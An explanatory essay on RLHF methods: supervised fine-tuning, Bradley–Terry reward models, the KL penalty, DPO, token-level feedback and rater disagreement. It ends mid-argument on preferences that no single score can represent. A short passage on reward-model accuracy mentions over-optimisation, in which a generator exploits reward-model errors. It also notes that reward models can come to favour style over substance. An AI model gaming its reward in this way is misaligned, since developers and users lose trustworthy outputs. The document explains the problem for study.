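# Why learning from human preferences uses reward models and reinforcement learning instead of ordinary supervised training

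## What do supervised training and human rankings each provide?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgements of their outputs. People compare outputs for the same prompt and mark which is better. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, on those judgements to score any output. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model until its outputs score well. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

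Using a scoring network and reinforcement learning to learn from human rankings looks roundabout, because supervised training can already train a language model on human data by collecting good outputs and raising their probability. Whether rankings require the extra steps depends on what each kind of data contains and what each kind of training can do with it. From here on, the *generator* is the language model being trained, which reinforcement learning papers call the policy.

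### How a generator assigns a probability to an output

A generator produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and a sampling procedure draws one of them. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities along the way:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

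Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an output of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$.

Suppose a factual question has only three possible answers. Answer A is correct and clear, B is correct but rambling, and C is fabricated. The generator gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so without further training it fabricates an answer 60% of the time. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, A has probability 0.1 if it consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. A real generator spreads its probability over an enormous number of strings rather than three.

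### What supervised fine-tuning does with a demonstration

A *demonstration* is an output that a person has written or approved as an example for the generator to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y^*$ and minimises the negative logarithm of the demonstration's probability:

$$L(x, y^*) = -\log \pi(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

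The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token of the demonstration adds its own term to the loss and provides a training signal. If someone writes answer A as the demonstration, the loss is 0.69 + 0.92 + 0.69 = 2.30 (with natural logarithms). It would fall to zero if the generator gave A a probability of 1. Each update changes the weights to make A's tokens more probable. Since the probabilities of all answers sum to one, B and C together lose as much probability as A gains, even though the demonstration doesn't include them.

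This is the same loss that developers use in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, but the data is different. The loss measures likelihood, which is only loosely tied to quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists three ways the two differ. The loss doesn't distinguish between an important error, such as an invented fact, and a trivial one, such as a different synonym. It also rewards the generator for imitating every demonstration, including the poor ones. Finally, the generator predicts each token after a human-written beginning in training, but in use it continues its own text, where its earlier mistakes can leave it with text unlike what it was trained on.

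*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) provides some direct evidence of the gap. The team fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on demonstrations for 16 passes through the data. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass, but human ratings of the outputs kept improving with more passes. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have produced a model whose outputs people liked less.

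Demonstrations are also costly, and for some tasks people cannot produce them at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a non-human body, where a person can recognise the right movement without being able to perform it. Text poses a milder version of this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that there is rarely one correct response for qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

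### What a comparison records

A *comparison* is a human judgement that one output is better than another for the same prompt. In the three-answer example, raters saw only B and C, and they preferred B. The dataset therefore holds the prompt, B and C, and a label marking B as the winner, but nothing about A.

Liu and colleagues discuss a real example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, said its knowledge was current as of its last update, and advised the user to check recent sources because political positions change. The rater preferred the longer answer, presumably because of the name, but the label does not record the reason. The rater may have liked the caveats, or only tolerated them, or might have preferred the bare name "Cyril Ramaphosa" to both answers.

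The label omits the reason for the choice and usually the size of the difference. Some interfaces ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer, on scales of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that developers have often reduced these ratings to a binary label before fitting the reward model. Most importantly, a comparison shows only that the rater preferred one answer to the other, and both may be wrong.

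In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people for absolute scores and found that they struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. In tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores. Christiano and colleagues likewise found comparisons easier to give in some domains and no less useful. Their raters could also judge two clips equally good, which split the label evenly between them, or impossible to compare, which excluded the pair from the data.

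A *ranking* is a set of comparisons that makes better use of a rater's reading time. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank between four and nine outputs per prompt. An ordering of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four outputs yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. Ziegler and colleagues instead had people pick the best of four, which shows that the winner beat the other three but not how those three compare with each other. But a ranking covers only the outputs the rater saw, so if all nine answers are fabricated, the 36 comparisons don't provide a correct one.

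The judgements are also noisy, so any training method has to treat a single comparison as weak evidence. Raters working for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time, against 50% by chance for pairs. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other about 60% of the time when picking the best of four, against 25% by chance. They agreed with their hired labellers less often, 38% of the time on a positive-sentiment task and 46% on summaries.

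### The three-stage pipeline

The usual method uses both demonstrations and rankings. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, the first stage is SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. In the second stage, people rank outputs sampled from the resulting generator for about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model is fitted to the rankings. The third stage uses about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The generator writes an answer to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updates the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely.

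In the second stage, fitting the reward model is itself ordinary supervised learning. The model takes a prompt and an output and assigns them a numerical score. The training loss compares the differences between scores with the raters' choices, using the Bradley–Terry model, which relates the probability that one output wins to the gap between the two scores. A ranking can therefore serve as a training label for a network that produces scores, but it is harder to use for training the generator, which has to produce text.

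The third stage also needs a brake. The reward model is an imperfect fit to limited data, and a generator free to chase its score may drift into strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting generator, the *reference model*, and charge the generator for departing from it. The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In words, it is the average, over outputs drawn from the new generator, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the new generator makes them than the reference model does:

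$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the example the reference probabilities for A, B and C are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If training moves them to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the divergence is

$$0.1 \log\tfrac{0.1}{0.1} + 0.8 \log\tfrac{0.8}{0.3} + 0.1 \log\tfrac{0.1}{0.6} \approx 0.61.$$

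Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.78, so KL divergence depends on their order and is not a distance in the everyday sense. Putting all the probability on B gives a divergence of $\log(1/0.3) \approx 1.20$, and putting it all on A gives $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$. The divergence is large when probability moves to an answer that was rare at the start, even if that answer is the best one available.

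With this penalty the generator's objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues give two general reasons for the extra term: it keeps the generator's outputs varied, and it keeps them in the range where the reward model's scores still mean something. In their work on writing style the penalty had another job. Raters judged only the style, and the developers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

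### Where the pipeline came from

Christiano and colleagues first used the method outside language, training simulated robots and Atari players on comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and a learned reward scored the rest. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, and added the KL penalty from work on music and dialogue. Their style tasks needed only 5,000 comparisons. Their summarisers, trained on 60,000, mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising raters more closely and collecting 64,832 comparisons of summaries. Raters preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter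 generator to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a generator ten times the size with supervised training alone. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds, producing InstructGPT. Raters preferred its outputs to those of the SFT-only generator about 73% of the time.

These gains over SFT are large, but they are weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than they look, because in both language experiments the full pipeline's generator was trained using tens of thousands of human judgements that the SFT generator never received. The results are good evidence that comparisons contain useful information that the demonstrations had not supplied. They don't show whether a reward model and reinforcement learning are the only way, or even the best way, to use that information.

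### The argument for the extra machinery

The case for the pipeline comes down to four claims:

1. A supervised loss for a generator needs a target output. The formula for $L$ has a place for $y^*$, and without a $y^*$ there is nothing to compute.
2. A ranking supplies no such target. The raters preferred B to C, which does not make B the answer the generator should give, and they never saw A.
3. So comparisons must first become a score, which can then apply to any output, including ones like A that no rater has judged.
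4. Raising the score of text that the generator samples needs reinforcement learning.

Supervised training needs a target almost by definition. The "must" in the third claim and the "needs" in the fourth are much stronger, and neither follows from what comes before it. A developer could make B the target and accept the rambling. People could also supply the missing output. Ziegler and colleagues themselves cite a dialogue project whose developers asked users what the system should have said and continued with supervised training. The most direct challenge is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the generator on comparisons using a classification loss, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage.

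## Why is a ranking not a training target for a generator?

A developer who has only a ranking can still try supervised training on it. The simplest methods are to copy the winner, make the loser less likely, or label each output with its rank. Each method discards information the raters provided or requires information they didn't, although copying winners and suppressing losers both work in some conditions.

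### Imitating the winner

In the three-answer example, raters preferred B (correct but rambling) to C (fabricated), so a developer could treat B as a demonstration and run SFT on it. To see the effect, suppose the generator holds one raw score, or *logit*, for each answer and converts the logits $a$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(i) = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

This is a simplification, because a real generator computes logits for tokens and its answers share the same weights. The gradient of $\log \pi(B)$ is $1 - \pi(B)$ for B's own logit and minus the answer's probability for each of the others. One SFT step on B therefore changes the logits of A, B and C in proportion to

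$$(-0.1,\; +0.7,\; -0.6).$$

With a step size of 1, the probabilities move from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to about 0.09, 0.59 and 0.32. The generator now fabricates about half as often, which is a real improvement. But A, the best answer, has become less likely, and the odds of B against A have gone from 3 to 1 to nearly 7 to 1. (With a much smaller step A would gain slightly at first, because C's logit falls faster than A's. Repeated steps still end with B near 1 and A near zero.)

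The calculation doesn't use the fact that C lost. C's logit falls by 0.6 only because C had a probability of 0.6 and isn't B. The step would have been the same if B had beaten A narrowly or through a rater's mistake. If both outputs in a pair are fabricated, SFT on the winner trains the generator to fabricate.

How much harm this does depends on how the winners compare with what the generator already writes. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on winners worse than what those models could already produce. They took UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs written by language models, and removed every output from a model near or above the level of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The remaining winners were still better than the losers they beat. SFT on those winners lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's average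 over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, and a stronger 8-billion-parameter model's from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs, which uses the loser as well as the winner, raised the averages slightly, to 59.0 and 64.5.

A toy experiment by the same team makes the mechanism easier to see. They defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer, of which the untrained model produced 5.9 on average:

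| Training | Winner's headings | Loser's headings | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation helped when the example had more headings than the model's usual answer and hurt when it had fewer. DPO on two poor examples moved the model in the direction of the difference between them, far past either one. So a comparison between two bad outputs can still show which direction is better, and copying the winner discards that information. But the comparison doesn't show how far to go. In the 81-heading case, the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading, which nobody would want in a real answer.

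One could restrict imitation to winners that are good in absolute terms, but a ranking doesn't identify them. That takes a score.

### Lowering the loser's probability

The opposite of SFT on B is to reverse the loss on C and minimise $\log \pi(C)$. This loss has no lower bound. It starts at $\log 0.6 \approx -0.51$ and falls to about −4.6 when C's probability is 0.01 and about −13.8 when that probability is one in a million. The downward push on C's logit is $1 - \pi(C)$, so it grows from 0.4 towards 1 as C's probability approaches zero. Training therefore pushes hardest against C when the generator has almost stopped producing it, and because all answers share the same weights, this can damage other text.

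The freed probability also moves to the other outputs. The first step changes the three logits in proportion to (+0.1, +0.3, −0.4), and with a step size of 1 the probabilities become about 0.12, 0.44 and 0.44. B's logit rises three times as much as A's because B was three times as likely to begin with. The generator shifts towards whichever of the other outputs was already most likely, and for a real generator that could easily be another fabrication.

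Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, dealt with both problems in a narrower setting. They wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. For each unwanted token $c$ they added the loss

$$-\log\bigl(1 - \pi(c \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr).$$

This loss is about 0.92 when the token's probability is 0.6 and falls to zero as the probability does. Its push on the token's logit is now proportional to $\pi(c)$, so it shrinks as the token becomes less likely. The method also keeps the ordinary likelihood loss on the true next token, to move the freed probability there.

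Some of the probability can still go to other tokens. With equal weight on the two losses, the logit of every token other than the target and the unwanted one rises when the unwanted token has more than half the probability, and falls when it has less. If A, B and C were single tokens, with B as the target and C as the unwanted one, their logits would change in proportion to (+0.05, +1.15, −1.2). A's logit rises slightly only because C started at 0.6, and it would fall once C dropped below 0.5.

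Unlikelihood training worked well against repetition. When a model trained on Wikipedia articles with likelihood alone always chose the most likely next word, 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. The full version of unlikelihood training cut this to 5.8%, but its predictions of real text got slightly worse, and perplexity (lower is better) rose from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred its continuations to the baseline's 82% of the time. This fell to 59%, which was not a statistically significant preference, when the baseline used nucleus sampling, a way of drawing less repetitive text without retraining. A smaller group of researchers preferred the unlikelihood model in that same comparison 83% of the time.

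But Welleck and colleagues could use a mechanical rule to identify the unwanted tokens, which were those that had already appeared in the preceding text or that completed a repeated phrase, and they could take the right tokens from the Wikipedia articles. Knowing that C lost to B doesn't tell a developer which of C's tokens were bad or what should replace them, and most of C's tokens may have been fine. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) later combined the loss with reinforcement learning.

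### Using rank as a label

A developer might instead label B "first" and C "second" and train the generator to produce first-place outputs on request, but an output's rank depends on which others it is compared with. Raters who saw A and B together would put B second. The same text, for the same prompt, would then carry both labels even if every rater was careful and consistent. Ranks aren't comparable between prompts either, since the best of four fabrications gets a higher rank than the worst of four good answers.

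Real datasets compare outputs from a mix of sources. Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from the current generator, the initial one, various baselines and the human-written references, so how often a summary won depended partly on which summaries it was compared with. The reliability of the labels also varied with the pair and the labeller. Agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the weakest labellers on the closest pairs, to about 85%, for the best labellers on the clearest pairs. Taking the majority of three labels raised average agreement from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs.

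The data can still be useful. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that models can learn from well-labelled pairs even when every output in them is wrong, which fits the results from Geng and colleagues. But training has to treat each label as a comparison between two outputs, not as a grade for one of them.

### Why developers collect comparisons anyway

Rankings are awkward to train on, but people are asked for them mainly because judging an answer is easier than writing one. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that workers took about 6 minutes to compare four answers to a question that called for a paragraph-length reply. The people who built the underlying dataset reported that writing one such answer took about 15 minutes.

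Scoring each output separately would also be quicker than writing, and would avoid the problem with ranks. But people use scales differently. Suppose a rater reports $q(y) + b$, where $q(y)$ is the output's quality and $b$ is that rater's personal leniency. Two raters with different values of $b$ will give the same output different scores, and a tired rater's $b$ may drift during the day. When one rater compares two outputs, the leniency cancels:

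$$\bigl(q(y_1) + b\bigr) - \bigl(q(y_2) + b\bigr) = q(y_1) - q(y_2)$$

It cancels only if the raters agree on what makes an answer good. A rater who likes caveats and one who hates them will still disagree about which answer is better.

The evidence for drifting scales here is indirect. Stiennon and colleagues justify choosing comparisons over ratings by citing earlier work on evaluating dialogue. But their labellers also recorded how confident they were in each comparison on a nine-point scale, and the team calculated a separate cut-off for each labeller, above which it expected 80% agreement with the researchers' judgements. A 7 from one person presumably did not mean the same as a 7 from another. The team did use seven-point quality ratings in its evaluations, so it must have thought absolute scores had some value.

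Comparing long outputs is also hard work. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people needed about seven minutes to compare two long answers based on a source document. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu and colleagues found that a reward model trained on overall preferences picked the human choice in 57% of pairs, compared with 71% for a model trained on the narrower question of which answer left out less information.

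### Could people mark the bad tokens instead?

Comparisons are supposed to help with the three faults that Stiennon and colleagues found in likelihood training. One of them is that it weighs trivial and serious errors alike. Suppose a generator gives a probability of 0.5 to the correct name of a president and 0.5 to a wrong one, and elsewhere gives 0.5 each to "large" and "big". The loss is 0.69 in both places, but only the wrong name would mislead anybody.

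It's not obvious that any of these faults calls for rankings, let alone for reinforcement learning. Careless labels spoil a set of comparisons just as poor demonstrations spoil a set of examples. Any method that trains on the generator's own text can avoid the reliance on human-written beginnings. As for serious errors, a person who reads "the president of South Africa is Jacob Zuma" can simply highlight the name. A developer could then raise the probability of the good tokens and lower that of the bad ones:

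$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t} \delta_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\delta_t$ is positive for tokens marked good and negative for tokens marked bad. On this view a ranking is a wasteful detour. The rater knows which words are wrong, compresses that knowledge into a verdict on the whole output, and leaves the training algorithm to work out which words caused the verdict.

One reply is that this proposal *is* reinforcement learning, with a reward for each token instead of one at the end. That seems right mathematically, but rewarding each token would still remove the need to trace a single final score back through hundreds of tokens, and the need for a reward model on text that people have marked. A better reply is that people may not be able to judge quality token by token. An answer can be badly organised or miss the point without containing a wrong word.

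Machine translation offers a fairly direct test. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, asked ten German speakers, most of them students of translation, either to correct machine translations of English talks or just to mark the wrong words. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long. The team then fine-tuned the translation model on roughly a thousand sentences of each kind, using ordinary SFT for the corrections and the weighted loss above for the marks, with $\delta_t$ set to +0.5 or −0.5. The results are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation:

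| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.9 |
| All corrections | 24.6 |
| A fifth of the corrections (about the same human effort as the marks) | 24.1 |
| Marks, +0.5 and −0.5 | 24.6 |
| Marks, +1 and 0 | 24.4 |
| Random marks | 24.1 |
| Marks reduced to one weight per sentence | 24.5 |

So token marks did as well as full corrections, with much less effort and no reward model. The negative half of the loss has no lower limit, like the reversed loss on C, but this caused no visible trouble here, perhaps because the fine-tuning was so brief. The bottom row is less encouraging for the proposal, because spreading one weight evenly over each sentence gave nearly the same result. Knowing *which* words were wrong therefore added very little, possibly because the sentences were short.

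The marks had other weaknesses. Annotators agreed less about how much of a sentence to mark than about how much to correct (0.20 against 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also couldn't mark a missing word or wrong word order, because neither error belongs to a single token. They left 26% of sentences unmarked but corrected all but 0.3%, although Kreutzer and colleagues think people also corrected sentences that were fine.

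CH-Wang and colleagues addressed a different gap in the proposal, that a mark shows what to remove but not what to write. Their annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons, marking an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer. The generator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version was paired with the previous one and counted as the winner. Highlighting and ticking reasons took annotators only 9% longer than simply comparing two answers (455 seconds against 419), mainly because they had to read everything carefully in either case.

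Four human judges compared the resulting models, and the team converted their choices into Elo ratings, where a larger gap means more frequent wins. The model trained on stepwise rewrites scored 1634, against 1465 for one trained on ordinary comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 73% of the time, but the sample was small and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. Neither model used reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. SFT on the finished rewrites alone scored 1377, no better than the original model's 1383, so the gains came only when training also used the inferior versions. Training on these closely matched pairs with the standard DPO loss sometimes made the model degenerate, and a variant designed for such pairs gave the best results.

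However, agreement about which passages to highlight was negligible, which CH-Wang and colleagues attribute to people picking different faults from a long list of valid faults. Wu and colleagues also found low agreement on exact boundaries, but fairly high agreement on whether a given sentence contained an error, so they worked with clauses and sentences instead of tokens. Judges preferred their model's answers in 30.5% of cases and the ordinary RLHF model's in 24.5%, with the rest tied. In a separate test on toxic text, scoring each sentence instead of the whole output reduced toxicity from 0.130 to 0.081, so locating the faults helped more there than in translation.

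Yet Wu and colleagues kept both the reward models and the reinforcement learning. Their annotators had marked one answer per question, but during training the generator would write many new, unmarked answers. So the team trained one network to predict irrelevant or repetitive clauses and another to predict false sentences. Missing information can't be located in a particular clause or sentence, so they converted the annotations into comparisons between whole answers and trained a third network to give each answer a single score.

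## How does a reward model turn comparisons into a score, and can it be avoided?

The third claim in the argument for the pipeline was that comparisons must first become a score. Developers usually get that score from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items by paired comparisons. It assumes that every output $y$ for a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and that only the gap between two scores affects the chance of winning:

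$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability, and equal scores give 50%. Suppose in the three-answer example A (correct and clear) scores 2, B (correct but rambling) scores 1 and C (fabricated) scores 0. B beats C with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%, and A beats C with probability $\sigma(2)$, about 88%. Chess ratings use the same formula with a different unit, so a gap of 1 here is about 174 Elo points.

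### From the formula to a loss

Nobody observes the scores. Training has to find scores that make the raters' actual choices probable, so for a comparison in which $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that result:

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\bigr)$$

A network that scores B and C equally has a loss of 0.69. When B scores 1 and C scores 0, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose B and 1.31 if the rater chose C. Each training step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down. The size of the push equals the probability the model gave to the wrong result. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.27 when the winner leads by 1 and 0.12 when it leads by 2, so it shrinks as the model's prediction gets closer to the rater's choice.

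Training a reward model is a supervised classification task in which the input is a pair of outputs and the label is the winner. Developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that produces a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun work through the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the text (4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA). Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the difference between the two outputs' features. In practice developers usually train the whole network, but either way the resulting model can only score outputs, not generate them.

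### What the scores do and don't fix

Adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change the gaps between them, so it doesn't change the loss. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 fit the comparisons as well as 2, 1 and 0. Since raters only compare outputs for the same prompt, the added number can differ between prompts. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for an answer about South Africa is therefore no evidence that the poem is better. The size of the gaps does matter, since doubling 2, 1 and 0 would raise the predicted chance that raters prefer B to C from 73% to 88%.

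The missing constant doesn't change which generator is best under the objective in the pipeline's third stage, because it changes the expected reward on a prompt by the same amount whatever the generator writes. But it matters for a rule like "keep every output that scores above 1". Liu, Shi and Sun recommend either normalising the scores or using them only to compare outputs.

### How an output that nobody rated gets a score

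Raters never saw A, so it doesn't appear in the loss, and its score of 2 has to depend on comparisons from other prompts. Suppose the network computes only two features, whether an answer is correct and whether it is concise, each 0 or 1. B has features (1, 0), and C has (0, 0), assuming it also rambles. B's win over C gives weight to correctness. On another prompt, raters preferred a concise correct answer to a rambling correct one, which gives weight to concision. If both weights are 1, then A, with features (1, 1), scores 2.

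Real networks aren't given such convenient features, and they may learn the wrong ones. If the better answers in the training data tend to have tidier formatting, rewarding the formatting will fit the comparisons nearly as well as rewarding the content. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a clear example in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, from a test that varies the style of answers separately from their substance. An earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model picked the right answer 92.1% of the time when style favoured it, and 54.0% of the time, barely above chance, when style favoured the wrong one. The accuracy of their own 8-billion-parameter model fell much less, from 97.0% to 86.5%.

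### Rankings of more than two outputs

The simplest way to use a ranking of $K$ outputs is to split it into pairs and average the Bradley–Terry loss over them. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT. Averaging stops a nine-output ranking, with 36 pairs, from counting six times as much as a four-output ranking, with 6. They also kept all pairs from one prompt together in the same training step. When they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each output appeared in several pairs. Keeping the pairs together also takes less computation, since the network scores each output only once.

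The *Plackett–Luce model* treats the ranking as a whole. It supposes that the rater picks the best output from the full set, then the best of those remaining, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x, y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x, y_j)}}$$

If outputs A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance that A comes first is 0.67 and the chance that B then beats C is 0.73, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of about 0.49. With only two outputs, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. When people only pick a favourite, the formula's first factor alone is the right model, and Ziegler and colleagues used it when people chose the best of four outputs.

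Multiplying the three separate pair probabilities gives 0.47 for the same ranking, which is close. The results differ because independent pairs can form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single ranking can contain. The pairwise version assigns about 13% of its probability to such cycles. Both versions are supervised learning with the same kind of score, so choosing between them doesn't affect the argument about whether a score is needed.

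### What a reward model buys

A reward model can score outputs that nobody has rated, and it is also faster than human raters. Wu and colleagues found that people took six minutes to compare four answers. At that rate, one pass through InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts would take people about 3,100 hours. The generator also changes as it trains, so the next pass would need new judgements. A reward model can score the new outputs in a small fraction of that time.

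The reward model also averages over noisy labels. Suppose 73 raters out of 100 prefer B to C. The loss over their 100 judgements is lowest when the gap between the scores is about 1, because the predicted probability then matches the observed share. The 27 dissenting labels make the gap smaller and don't need to be corrected or removed. Since the network uses the same weights for all prompts, it can average in a similar way over thousands of comparisons that each have only one label.

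Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how agreement among judges affects reward models. They trained four reward models, each on 2,000 summary comparisons that several people had judged. The model trained on the pairs with the least agreement learned slowest and was clearly the least accurate. But the most accurate model was trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels, not on the most unanimous pairs. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a model learns only about obvious differences from near-unanimous pairs. Each condition used only one small dataset, so the ranking of the top models may not be reliable.

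Averaging removes only random errors. If raters consistently reward a confident tone because they don't check facts, more labels will teach the model to reward confidence more precisely. Experiments by Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that this kind of error matters a lot. When they added 12 million uncurated preference pairs from public sources to their training data, the resulting reward model was no better than the one they had started with. In a smaller experiment, labels from human annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. Labels from annotators who also had guidelines written for each pair, a search engine and other tools raised it to 74.2.

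### How much do raters agree, and how accurate are reward models?

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, analysed two public datasets in which several people judged the same material. In MultiPref, which contains pairwise judgements, raters split over which answer was better overall on 45.6% of pairs, with at least one rater on each side. A single dissenter counts as a split, so this doesn't mean raters agree only about half the time. Agreement also depended heavily on the question, and raters were fully consistent on 87.1% of pairs when they judged only which answer was less harmful. In HelpSteer2, people rated single answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and for 43.5% of answers the ratings spread over at least two points.

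Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in taste. Gooding and Mansoor report that agreement among the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project rose from between 65% and 80% to about 95% after they discussed their choices. This suggests that most of their disagreements were oversights that discussion could fix, or that they talked each other into a shared standard, which the general public has no chance to do.

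On PPE Preference, a test made of pairs judged by humans, the main 8-billion-parameter reward model from Liu, Zeng and colleagues predicted the human choice 77.3% of the time, and an experimental version reached 79.8%. In their comparison, earlier open reward models scored between 59% and 64%, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, scored 67.7% as a judge. The developers made these measurements themselves. An accuracy of 77% is better than it looks, because when 73% of people prefer B to C, even a perfect model of their preferences will fail to predict 27% of their individual choices.

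Disagreement doesn't explain every error. On pairs where one answer was verifiably correct, the same model chose it only 83.4% of the time. Its accuracy also varies by topic. On *RewardBench 2*, a test that Malik and colleagues (2025) built from new human-written prompts, it scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.2% on following precise instructions. A generator trained to raise its score can find and exploit such errors, a problem known as over-optimisation.

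### Is one number enough?

A single score per output can't distinguish indifference from disagreement. Gooding and Mansoor give the example of two summaries of a post about a road trip that received 11 votes each. The Bradley–Terry model gives them equal scores whether all 22 people found them interchangeable or half strongly preferred one and half strongly preferred the other.

Wang and colleagues replace the single score with a distribution. Their network refines random noise into a score, and running it 32 times on the same output gives 32 different scores. These scores fell into separate clusters for 37.6% of answers on which human raters were within one point of each other and 63.2% of answers that had received both high and low ratings, so the spread tracks human disagreement to some extent. Their model averaged 66.2% across several benchmarks, against 62.3% for a conventional model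 that they describe as matched in data and underlying network.

However, the highest average in their table, 76.9%, came from a Skywork model of similar size. It produces a single score and was trained on far more data. So far, better labels have improved accuracy more than richer scores have. To train a generator, Wang and colleagues still averaged their samples into one number.

### A preference that no score can represent

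There is a deeper objection to scores, which better labels wouldn't fix. Suppose someone asks for advice on learning to swim, and three raters rank a short answer, a detailed answer and a friendly one:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Detailed | Friendly |
| 2 | Detailed | Friendly | Short |
| 3 | Friendly | Short | Detailed |

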